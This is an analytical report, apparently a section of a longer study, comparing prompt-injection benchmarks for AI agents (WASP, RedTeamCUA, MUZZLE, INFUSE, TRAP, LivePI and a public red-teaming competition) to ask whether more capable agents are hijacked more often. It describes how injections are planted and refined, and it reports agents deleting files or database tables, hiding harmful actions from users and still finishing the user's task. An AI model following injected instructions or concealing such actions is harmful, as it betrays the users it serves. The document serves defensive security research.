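The formula fails when exposures succeed or fail for a shared reason, such as every victim using the same model. METR reports that on tasks near GPT-5's time horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and varied only on the rest. Zhao cites a count from Nguyen and Fithian in which repeated runs of a task all ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. These were ordinary tasks, but injections could well behave similarly. A success rate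 of 2% across 1,000 users might mean about 20 scattered victims. It could also mean a 2% chance that the injection works on the shared model and affects all 1,000 users, and a 98% chance that it affects nobody. The average is 20 victims in both cases, but the formula makes at least one victim almost certain, while the true chance in the second case is only 2%.

Applying the formula to an average success rate overstates how many targets repeated attempts will break into when some targets are harder than others. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied repeated attempts to solve mathematical problems and to jailbreak models. The formula held for each individual problem or prompt, but average success across all of them usually rose far more slowly, because a few very hard cases took many attempts. Suppose the average chance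 of success per attempt is 2%. If all targets are alike, 100 attempts on each will break into about 87% of them. If a fifth of the targets have a 10% chance and the rest have none, the same number of attempts will break into only about 20%.

The independence assumption also fails when defenders react. If an early victim reports the text and the vendor blocks it, later exposures are less likely to hijack an agent, so an attacker has reason to reach many victims quickly.

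### What would make damage fall

For damage to fall as competence rises, adoption has to fall faster than the combined rise in completion and harm. The most direct way is for more capable models to get better at recognising injections. Once an agent completes nearly every attack of a given kind and does as much harm as its reach allows, completion and harm can barely rise further, but adoption can still fall towards zero. Any further gain in recognition then reduces the damage from that kind of attack. Owners can undo this reduction by giving a better agent more tools and data, which raises the cap on harm.

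An agent may recognize the attack partway through. Suppose the better assistant has a 5% chance at each step of noticing that the payment has nothing to do with its user's request and stopping. Its chance of completing each step of the fraud falls from 99% to about 94%, and its chance of completing the whole fraud falls from 82% to 29%. A longer attack gives the agent more chances to notice, which offsets some of the damage added by competence. Noticing protects the user less if the money has already gone.

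Published tests make both outcomes plausible. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) found that web agents often started on injected goals but rarely finished them, so damage could grow a lot as agents become more competent. But Liao and colleagues recorded fewer successful attacks on a newer, stronger Claude model than on its predecessor.

An attack success rate alone can't show how much that rate could rise as an agent becomes more competent. An agent that adopts 80% of injected goals and completes 5% of those has a success rate of 4%, and so does one that adopts 5% and completes 80%. If adoption rates stay the same, a new model that raises the first agent's completion rate to 80% would raise its success rate to 64%. The second agent's success rate would reach only 5% even if it completed every goal it adopted.

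## Experiments that separate taking up a goal from achieving it

A few experiments check separately whether the agent starts on the attacker's goal and whether the harm happens. Agents from early 2025 often started on the goal but seldom achieved it. Some later agents completed nearly every simple attack they started, so their users' safety depended on the agent not starting. These experiments are weaker evidence about planning, because most of the injections told the agent which page to open or what to do there.

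### Agents that started but seldom finished

Evtimov and colleagues at Meta built the WASP benchmark in 2025 on clones of the code-hosting site GitLab and the forum site Reddit. The attacker is an ordinary member of the site, who can open issues and write posts or comments but can't alter the page or anyone else's text. There are 21 attacker goals, such as deleting the user's project, making the attacker its owner or changing the user's email address. The user asks the agent to do something easy, such as commenting on an issue. Each agent went through 84 trials.

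In each trial, GPT-4o judged from the agent's reasoning and actions whether the injection had diverted the agent from the user's request. A fixed rule checked the state of the site, for example whether the project still existed. Agents took up the attacker's goal in 16.7 to 85.7% of trials and achieved it in 0 to 16.7%. The table below converts the paper's rates into numbers of trials and divides finished attacks by diversions, assuming that every finished attack also counted as a diversion. It leaves out runs in which the researchers added a warning about injections.

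| Model | What the agent works with | Took up the goal (of 84) | Achieved it | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Page text | 29 | 2 | 7% |
| GPT-4o | Page text | 27 | 1 | 4% |
| GPT-4o | Page text and labelled screenshots | 36 | 3 | 8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Browser tools | 45 | 0 | 0% |
| o1, set-up text in the system message | Browser tools | 72 | 14 | 19% |
| o1, set-up text in the developer message | Browser tools | 49 | 13 | 27% |
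| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A whole desktop | 49 | 5 | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | A whole desktop | 45 | 3 | 7% |

Evtimov and colleagues labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand and found that it took a step towards the attacker's goal in nearly half of the cases. It then often clicked on something unrelated, even when its reasoning showed that it was still pursuing the attack, and sometimes it went back to the user's request. The researchers called this failure to finish attacks "security through incompetence". OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, was better at picking the right element on a page and finished more of the attacks it started.

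The same agents also did poorly on ordinary tasks on the two sites without any injections, with o1 succeeding 21% of the time, GPT-4o 14 to 19% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2%. Claude had to open a browser and log in by itself, which used up many of its actions, and it tended to forget which address to start from. It did better at the attacker's tasks than at its users' tasks, perhaps because the injection supplied the address of the right page.

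The two o1 rows show that lower adoption doesn't always protect the user. Moving the set-up text from one kind of message to another cut diversions from 72 to 49, but successful attacks only fell from 14 to 13. Most of the diversions it prevented would apparently have failed anyway, so the share of diversions that ended in a successful attack rose.

The form of the injection mattered too. The attacker's instruction was in plain text in half of the trials and hidden inside the address of a link in the other half. With links, o1 took up 41 of 42 goals and achieved 4, while with plain text it took up only 31 but achieved 10. An agent may count as diverted just for following the link, so the adoption rate for links probably measures willingness to click as well as willingness to attack.

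### WASP after the models improved

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) ran WASP on newer models in *Meta-SecAlign*. Gemini 2.5 Flash took up 44.1% of the goals and achieved 14.3%, so it completed about 32% of those it took up. That completion rate is higher than any agent's in the original tests, which fits the prediction that better agents would finish more attacks. But Gemini 3 Pro took up and achieved the goal in only one of 84 trials (1.2%), and GPT-5 took up none.

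These near-zero rates apply to attacks that people wrote by hand for the models of early 2025. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original attacks no longer work on recent models and that the benchmark itself has weaknesses. On GitLab, the user asked the agent to comment on an issue, and the agent could do this without reading the description, which contained the injection. The issue also had an implausible title, "A note from a gentleman thief". Nikolić and colleagues gave the issues plausible titles, changed the request so that the agent had to read the description, and replaced the old injection template. They also had a second model rewrite attacks that failed. After these changes, Claude Sonnet 4 carried out 17% of the attacks, give or take 8 points.

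*ceLLMate* (2025) makes the same criticism of WASP's fixed attacks, which no longer challenge defences much. A low score on WASP today could therefore mean that a model resists injections or merely that it recognises old ones.

Later papers also use WASP's two measures differently. To be cautious, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts an attack as successful if it diverts the agent from the user's task, even if the attacker's goal is never achieved. Under that rule, the attack success rate for o1 in the first of its two set-ups would be 86% instead of 17%.

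### RedTeamCUA: starting at the injection

Many of WASP's goals require working through several web pages, but RedTeamCUA, from Liao and colleagues, includes attacks that take a single command. It connects an Ubuntu desktop to copies of a cloud drive, a forum and a chat service. The user asks the agent to look something up online and act on it, for example by installing a program described in a forum post. The attacker adds text falsely claiming that the installation requires a harmful step, such as deleting a system folder. Nine user tasks, 24 attacker goals and four wording variants make 864 cases. A script checks whether the harm occurred, and GPT-4o judges whether the agent tried to cause it.

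In the main setting, called Decoupled Eval, the agent starts on the page that contains the injection and has 10 steps. Each case runs three times. It counts as an attempt if the agent attempts the attack in any run, and as a success if the agent succeeds in any run. By this measure, GPT-4o attempted 92.5% of the attacks and succeeded in 66.2%.

Best-of-three figures overstate what happens in a single run, and dividing one by the other doesn't give a true completion rate. But Liao and colleagues also report how often at least two runs succeeded and how often all three did. Adding the three shares and dividing by three gives the average success rate of a single run. For GPT-4o that is (66.2 + 54.3 + 42.3)/3, or 54.3%. The same calculation works for attempts:

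| Agent | Attempts per run | Successes per run | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 54% | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 31% | 65% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45% | 29% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 60% | 21% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 49% | 32% | 66% |
| Operator, with every request approved | 29% | 18% | 60% |
| Operator, with its checks working | 5% | 3% | 53% |

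Operator is an OpenAI agent that asks its user to confirm critical actions and raises an alarm when it detects an injection. These checks cut the attack success rate from 18% to 3%, but only if the user heeds them.

Agents completed far more attacks here than in WASP, even though some of the models are the same, probably in large part because the attacks differ in length. Attacks that aimed to delete or alter files succeeded against GPT-4o in at least one of three runs in 90 to 95% of cases. No agent ever managed to send a private file out through the cloud drive or the forum, although GPT-4o tried in 73% of cases with the drive and 88% with the forum. This attack requires an agent to find the file, copy its contents and post them, and Liao and colleagues attribute the failures to the agents' limited abilities. The 10-step limit may also have stopped some agents that would otherwise have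 finished.

### RedTeamCUA: starting from the beginning

In the second setting, called End2End, the agent begins where a real user would and has to find the page itself. It has 50 steps. Liao and colleagues used only the 50 cases with the highest attack success in the main setting, and read through every run by hand. The outcomes for Anthropic's computer-use agents were:

| Agent | Never reached the injection | Ignored or detected it | Tried and failed | Succeeded |
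|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 | 3 | 7 | 25 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 9 | 6 | 24 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 30 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 38 of 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 of 50 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also stopped abruptly in 10 runs, and the outcomes listed for it add up to only 47. The 83% success rate for Opus 4.5 is based on 46 cases. If attacks had failed in the other four, the rate would be 76%.

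Claude 3.7 Sonnet finished 25 of the 32 attacks it tried (78%), while Opus 4.5 finished 38 of 39 (97%). This is the best evidence so far that attacks succeed more often when the agent is more competent. More competent agents also found the injection more often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was safe in 15 cases only because it never found the page with the injection. Opus 4 missed the page in 11 cases, and the three newest agents missed it in only two cases combined. The formula for expected damage leaves out this effect because it only covers what happens after an agent reads the attacker's text.

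On these tasks, Opus 4.6 completed every attack it took up, so a lack of ability no longer protected its user. Its success rate fell to 50% only because it recognised the other half of the injections and said so in its reasoning, which Opus 4.5 did only three times. Each injection began with two statements that it was important, so a less conspicuous one might have escaped detection more often.

A user might not notice a successful attack. When attacks on Operator and Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in this setting, the agent always completed the user's own task as well.

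The two settings differ in the starting point, the number of steps, the choice of cases and the way of counting, so their results can't be pooled. For example, the attack success rate against the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 43% across all the cases in the main setting, 100% on the 50 selected cases in the same setting, and 50% when the agent had to find the page first. The fair comparison with the 83% for Opus 4.5 is the 50%; using the 43% would make the rate appear to have almost doubled. The 92.5% attempt rate is for GPT-4o in the main setting, so it can't be combined with the success rate of Opus 4.5 in the other.

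### Attacks abandoned partway

A hijacked agent can fail to finish the attacker's task because it can't do it, or because it returns to its user's task. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker whose results help to distinguish these cases. MUZZLE first runs the target agent on the user's task to see which parts of a site it reads. It then gives the same agent the attacker's objective as an ordinary task and records the steps. It condenses those steps into an instruction, plants it where the agent will look, and rewrites or moves it if the attack fails.

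A judge model scores each attack as failed if the agent ignores the injection, partial if it adopts the injected goal but does not complete it, and successful if it adopts and completes it. The published counts of partial attacks include the successful ones, so they measure how often the agent adopted the goal.

On a forum site, Syros and colleagues ran three attacker goals five times each on three models. GPT-4.1 took up the goal in 10 of 15 runs and Qwen3-VL-32B in 9, and both achieved it every time they took it up. GPT-4o took it up in 12 runs but achieved it in only 7. Four of its five unfinished attempts were at deleting the user's account, which it began in all five runs and completed in one. Syros and colleagues report that GPT-4o often recovered midway and went back to the user's task, especially when the next action was irreversible. A low completion rate can therefore reflect late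 caution rather than poor skills.

The harness also affects whether an agent recovers. With GPT-4o on a code-hosting site, BrowserUse took up 11 goals in 15 runs and finished 3, while Agent-E took up 9 and finished 7. BrowserUse reasons and acts in a single loop, which occasionally let it notice that it had left its original task. Agent-E divides the work between a planner and a component that operates the browser. The planner receives only a report of whether each step succeeded, so it can't see what the browser component is doing after an injection hijacks it. The numbers are small, but both agents used the same model, so its general ability can't explain the difference.

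In the most elaborate attacks, text on one site led the agent to damage something on another. In two of five runs, an agent browsing classified advertisements used stored credentials to log in to a separate database tool and deleted a table of orders. Only the attacker had mentioned the database, and MUZZLE had already found the steps by having the agent rehearse them.

The attack text can matter as much as the agent. Syros and colleagues compared MUZZLE's finished attacks with WASP's template over 10 runs on each of three sites. MUZZLE's attacks succeeded in 86.7% of runs and WASP's in 20%. The comparison favours MUZZLE because they chose goals for which it had already found a working attack, but the gap is still large.

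### Coding agents with robot arms

Coding agents can now operate a robot arm by looking through its cameras and writing code to move it. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) tests the most recent models, three GPT-6 models in Codex, on 36 simulated tasks. In the injection cases, the user's request is harmless, but the agent has to read an email, a vendor's update notes or output from the robot's driver that contains the attacker's text.

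Injections succeeded in either 81.8% or 90.9% of cases for each of the five combinations of model and reasoning effort. These percentages match 9 and 10 successes out of 11, so the models probably differ by only one case.

Human annotators sorted the runs into successes, refusals and failed attempts. They counted 82 to 91% as successes and none as refusals. If the remaining runs were all real attempts at the injected goal, the agents adopted every injected goal. But the categories have no obvious place for an agent that ignores the injection and continues with the user's task. If annotators counted such runs as failed attempts, the agents adopted fewer of the injected goals and completed a larger share of those they adopted.

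Some of the attacks were also very short. In one, an email gives the turning limit of one of the arm's joints as 40 degrees, when the real limit is 320. The agent changes the limit in a configuration file, which restricts the arm from then on. Sun and Zhang count this as a success once the file has changed, whether or not the arm moves. In another, an email contains a request to press Enter while a prompt to install malicious software is on the screen. The arm presses the physical key, which bypasses the confirmation that the agent's software would have required. Sun and Zhang also ran five tasks on a real arm, but none involved an injection.

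The study concludes that greater capability brings greater risk. Across all its tasks, unsafe outcomes with GPT-6 Astra rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 94% at high effort. For injections alone, however, the rate was 91% at both low and high effort, and 82% at medium. The overall rise came from the other two kinds of task, in which the user asks for something harmful or makes an innocent request that is dangerous in the circumstances. The injection results still show that recent models can be easy to hijack. GPT-5 resisted all of WASP's attacks, but most of this study's injections worked on its successors. This may be because a wrong joint limit looks like information the task needs, whereas WASP's attacks made odder claims, such as that the agent had to delete a project before it could comment on an issue.

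### How far the measurements can be trusted

Adoption is harder to measure than success. A script can check whether a file is gone, but a person or a model has to judge whether the agent was trying to delete it. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) shows how much the results depend on the judge. The study scored 14,560 runs of one agent harness with two judges. They nearly agreed on the rate of full success, at 5.6% and 5.3%, but one found partial compliance in 2.0% of runs and the other in 7.3%. If both outcomes count as adoption, the completion rate, meaning the share of adopted goals that were fully achieved, is 73% according to one judge and 42% according to the other, so small differences in this rate between studies mean little.

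The experiments also tested planning only lightly. WASP's injections give the address of the page to visit and the action to take there. MUZZLE's injections contain steps taken from a rehearsal. An agent still needs skill to follow such directions through a cluttered website, but it doesn't have to work out how to reach the goal.

RedTeamCUA is a small exception, because half of its injections contain the exact command to run and the other half describe the action in words. When users worded their own requests vaguely, GPT-4o carried out about 64% of the attacks that came with commands and 70% of those described in words, averaged over the three sites. The figures were 42% and 53% for the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but 38% and 31% for that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So leaving out the command often didn't lower an attacker's success rate. But turning "delete this folder" into a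 command takes very little planning, and commands may have looked more out of place than descriptions in some settings, such as a chat.

The results from WASP's 17% to the robot study's 91% should not be read as a trend over time, because GPT-4o's results alone varied nearly as much as those between the oldest and newest agents. It took up 18 to 43% of the goals with WASP's attacks and no added warning, but about 80% in RedTeamCUA and 78% in MUZZLE's main tests. Its completion rate was 4 to 13% in WASP, 68% in RedTeamCUA and 42% in MUZZLE. These rates differed because the harness, the attack text and the length of the tasks had changed. Developers also train their models differently, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) found that resistance depended more on model family and training than on raw capability. RedTeamCUA's End2End results come closest to a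 controlled series, since the cases and attacks stayed the same while Anthropic's models changed, but each new model brought new abilities and new defences at once.

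## Whether more competent models are harder to hijack

In the RedTeamCUA tests, Claude Opus 4.6 completed every attack it adopted, so its users' safety depended on the adoption rate. That rate could rise as models improve, because a more competent model may follow instructions more faithfully, whoever wrote them. It could also fall, because the model may understand its situation better and notice that an email contains instructions aimed at it.

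The same model could get better at spotting crude commands and also become more willing to carry out a request that looks like part of its job.

### AgentDojo's finding in 2024

More capable models were easier to attack in tests with AgentDojo, a framework that researchers at ETH Zurich published in 2024. It simulates office work, banking, travel booking and the messaging service Slack, and pairs users' tasks with attackers' tasks in over 900 combinations. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, which shares two authors with AgentDojo, explains that an injection exploits the same skill at following instructions and using tools that makes a model useful. Its tests showed a similar pattern in two small open models. Gemma3-4B resisted more attacks than Qwen3-4B but was also worse at its users' tasks.

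AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if the agent completes the attacker's task in full, so a weak model that attempts the task and fails gets the same score as one that ignores the injection. The higher attack success rate against better models could mean that they adopted more injected goals, or only that they completed more of them.

### A public competition with 41 scenarios

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports on a three-week competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several AI developers. In the competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. The agents called tools, wrote code or operated a screen. In each scenario, the agent was partway through a job and about to read a passage that the contestant controlled. In one, the user asked about urgent emails, and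 the contestant wanted the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid this from the user in its reply.

Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% against Haiku 4.5, 4.8% against Kimi K2 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants succeeded at least once against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

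Within the Claude family, the more capable models resisted attacks better. Across all 13 models, attack success correlated only weakly with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and the correlation could easily have arisen by chance (r = -0.31, p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on that test, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. The paper concludes that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models, resisted attacks far better than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

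The requirement to hide the attack makes the differences within the Claude family look larger than they are. The paper also reports how often a harmful action passed the check on the agent's reply. Dividing the success rate by that share gives a rough figure for how often the agent took the harmful action at all:

| Model | Harmful action taken and hidden | Share of harmful actions hidden | Harmful action taken |
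|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 24% | about 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37% | about 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 42% | about 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 53% | about 16% |

Opus 4.5 was thus about 1.5 times as resistant as Haiku 4.5, not 2.6 times. Much of its apparent lead came from replies that revealed the attack after the agent had acted. The comparison is also flawed because Haiku ran with step-by-step reasoning on, while the two larger Claude models ran without it.

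Unlike most real attackers, the contestants saw the whole conversation before they wrote anything and knew the exact action the agent had to take. The paper therefore calls its rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. But these rates are averages that include every failed attempt by 464 people of mixed ability. Once an attack had worked on a Claude or GPT model, it worked again on the same model at least half the time, so an attacker who tests a text first can expect a success rate far above 0.5%.

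### Injections that look like part of the job

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a competent model can be more obedient to injected instructions. It tested 19 models as command-line agents, combining 40 tasks, such as debugging and deploying software, with 56 attacks placed in files, settings, archives and terminal output. A judge model counted a run as compromised if the injected text influenced what the agent did, so the results are closer to adoption rates than to completion rates.

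| Model | User tasks completed without an attack | Compromised, by the judge | Compromised, by automatic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 65.0% | 8.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 12.6% | 19.6% |

GPT-5 was much better than GPT-5-Nano at its users' tasks, but attacks compromised it three times as often. It often treated injected instructions as a prerequisite of its task and carried them out alongside the user's request. It still completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a user who looked only at the result would rarely have suspected an attack.

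GPT-5.4 did as well as GPT-5 on ordinary tasks but was compromised half as often, which suggests that training can lower adoption without lowering competence. The size of the improvement is uncertain because automatic checks, which look for traces such as a stolen file or a changed password, showed a much smaller drop than the judge did. People who labelled a sample of the runs also found that the judge tended to miss compromises.

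Nguyen and colleagues compared 16 models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, with how often attacks on those models succeeded. The correlation was weak, at -0.28, and almost the same as in the competition. The comparison left out GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest compromise rate, 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues attribute that to a cost limit that cut its runs short.

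The competition also included GPT-5, which was among the more resistant models. The two results are compatible because a model's resistance depends on the kind of attack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* found that commands claiming special authority often worked on Qwen3-4B at the first attempt. GPT-5 mostly ignored them and continued with the user's task, and the injections that did succeed against it fitted in with that task.

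OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering (manipulating people) more than simple commands to ignore earlier instructions. An agent can't refuse every instruction it reads in a file, because installing software often requires following the steps in a README. A more competent agent is better at finding and completing such steps, which helps an attacker who can make a harmful step look necessary.

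### Attacks that work on many models

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the same 630 combinations of task and injection, using copies of sites such as Gmail and Amazon. An attack counted as successful if the agent clicked the attacker's link or button. Clicking takes very little competence, so the success rate measures adoption almost exclusively.

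| Model | User tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |

Across all six models, the correlation between competence and resistance to hijacking is close to zero. The two most competent agents resisted well, but so did the least competent, Llama 4 Maverick, which may have been safe mainly because it accomplished little of anything.

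On average, 82.5% of the attacks that hijacked GPT-5 also hijacked each of the other models, compared with 39.1% of those that hijacked DeepSeek-R1. Korgul and colleagues conclude that an attacker can develop an attack on the strongest model and expect it to work on weaker ones.

Those two figures differ partly because far fewer attacks hijacked GPT-5 (80 of the 630) than DeepSeek-R1 (273). The published percentages imply that 71 attacks hijacked both, which is 89% of GPT-5's failures but only 26% of DeepSeek-R1's. The size of the overlap is more useful, because only about 35 attacks would have hijacked both models if their failures were unrelated. An attack that beats GPT-5 is therefore more likely than most to beat DeepSeek-R1.

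The organisers of the Gray Swan competition found a similar pattern when they reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44 to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model, succeeded against Opus 4.5. One group of nearly identical attack texts had worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

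A resistant model is therefore fairly safe from attacks developed on weak ones. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* found the same for strings of seemingly random characters developed on Qwen3-4B, which succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But this protection is limited, because anyone can pay for access to a leading model and develop attacks on that instead.

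### The same model in different software

The harness can undo a model's resistance to hijacking. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) ran 169 attacks on OpenClaw, an agent with access to local files and outside services, using real test accounts for email and chat and a real cryptocurrency wallet. The overall attack success rate ranged from 10.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

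All 15 attacks sent through group chats succeeded on all five models. OpenClaw passed messages from other chat members to the model in the role of the user, so the model received a stranger's request as if it came from its owner. These attacks account for 15 of the 18 that succeeded against Opus 4.6. Only 3 of the 154 attacks sent through other channels worked on it.

A different harness can also make attacks less likely to succeed. Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 attacks that had worked in their simple command-line harness, this time in Claude Code or Codex, and only 22% worked. Some of that drop may be chance, since an attack that works once may fail the next time, but it is large enough that a model's compromise rate in one harness is a poor predictor of its rate in another.

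### Attackers who adapt and try again

Most tests use attacks written before the model under test existed. CAISI showed how misleading this can be in tests of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This version resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for this model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks not used to develop it. The new attacks, developed in AgentDojo's office setting, also worked in its other three settings.

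CAISI also measured how repeating an attack affects its chance of success. Across five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded, so the agent must have consistently resisted or bungled some of the attacks.

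GPT-5 shows a similar effect at much lower rates. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, another model wrote and refined the injections. The two best kinds of attack succeeded against GPT-5 in only about 5% of trials. But over four independent attempts to develop an injection, one succeeded at least once on 30% of the 80 pairs of user task and attacker task, and the other on about 14%.

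An attack's success also depends on which model writes it. When GPT-5 wrote the general-purpose injections instead of the weaker GPT-5-mini, the injections' success rate against GPT-5 rose from 0.4% to 4.7%. Progress in AI therefore helps attackers as well as defenders, and a model that resists last year's automated attacks may not resist attacks written by a newer model.

*SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2026 on 50 cases from RedTeamCUA. It compared the benchmark's fixed injection with two versions of an automated attacker, one that learned from its failures and one that didn't. The attacker had up to 10 attempts per case. An attack counted as a success only if the agent also completed the user's task.

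| Model | Fixed injection | Up to 10 attempts, no learning | Up to 10 attempts, with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | 34% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 28% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash would look immune if it were tested only with the fixed injection. The fixed injection also exaggerates Anthropic's progress. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the attack success rate fell to a quarter of its former level with the fixed injection, but only to 44% with the attacker that learned. Anthropic still made a real improvement in about three months. Some of what the attacker learned carried over to other models. One lesson from attacking Opus 4.6 raised the success rate on Gemini 3.5 Flash from 8% to 18% without further learning.

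### What developers report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect injections in an automated test, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks came from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated red-teaming agent, and the figures are averages over individual attacks. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models to resist injection, so Astra's result may partly reflect training against the same attacker.

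Results for the three GPT-5.6 models go against the idea that more capable models are harder to hijack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* lists attack success rates of 3.77% for Sol (the flagship), 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. The differences are small, but the order is the reverse of that in the Claude 4.5 family.

How often attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeed depends on the type of agent, the number of attempts and the safeguards around the model. In Anthropic's system card, as quoted by VentureBeat, no attack on a constrained coding agent succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one attack succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

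Digital Applied (2026) quotes Anthropic's card, which gives adaptive attacks on coding agents a success rate of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. The rate for Opus 4.8 is higher than the zero for Opus 4.6, more likely because Anthropic's attacks had become stronger than because the model had become worse at resisting attacks on code. For this reason, only figures from the same test are worth comparing.

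Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5, a sibling of Fable 5, achieved the best result yet on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan. On coding and computer-use safety tests, however, Mythos 5 scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

None of these figures covers the latest models, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Each developer's results have varied too much from model to model and test to test to extrapolate safely.

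### Has adoption fallen fast enough?

For damage not to rise, adoption has to fall in proportion to the rise in completion and harm. The tests above offer several comparisons between an older or smaller model and a newer or larger one:

| Change of model | Test | Attack success | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks | 3.77% to 0.21% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 | Anthropic's adaptive attacks on coding agents | 2.09% to 0.41% | 20% |
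| Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro | Reruns of attacks from the competition | 45% to 16% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 | Xiong and colleagues, attacker that learns | 54% to 24% | 44% |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 | INFUSE, by the judge | 26.3% to 12.6% | 48% |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 | INFUSE, by automatic checks | 25.8% to 19.6% | 76% |
| GPT-5-Nano to GPT-5 | INFUSE, by the judge | 8.4% to 26.3% | 313% |

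These attack success rates count only attacks that the agent both adopted and completed. Most of the attacks are short, though, and a capable agent can complete nearly all the short attacks it adopts, so changes in the rates are a rough guide to changes in adoption. The Gemini comparison is biased in favor of the newer model, since some of the attacks were chosen because they worked on the older one.

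Suppose an upgrade cuts the chance of a fatal error from 2% to 1% per step. The completion rate then rises from 36% to 61% for a 50-step attack, and from 13% to 37% for a 100-step attack. For expected damage to stay the same, adoption has to fall to about 60% of its former level for the 50-step attack and 36% for the 100-step attack.

By this standard, adoption has probably fallen fast enough for 50-step attacks when an owner moves to a newer model from the same developer, except in the automatic checks on GPT-5.4. For 100-step attacks, only the developers' own tests clearly show a fast enough fall. The Gemini result is borderline even with its advantage, and the fall in the other independent tests is too small.

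Upgrading from a small model to a large one can make an agent much more vulnerable to hijacking. In the INFUSE tests, GPT-5 adopted about three times as many injected goals as GPT-5-Nano and was also better at completing them. GPT-5.4 adopted half as many as GPT-5 but was no better at ordinary tasks. Adoption seems to fall when developers train models against injection, and how well they do this may vary from one model to the next.

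Meeting the condition only stops damage from growing. At Astra's rate of 0.21%, an agent that read 1,000 injections as good as GPT-Red's would still carry out about two of them.

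## Tests of agents given only an objective

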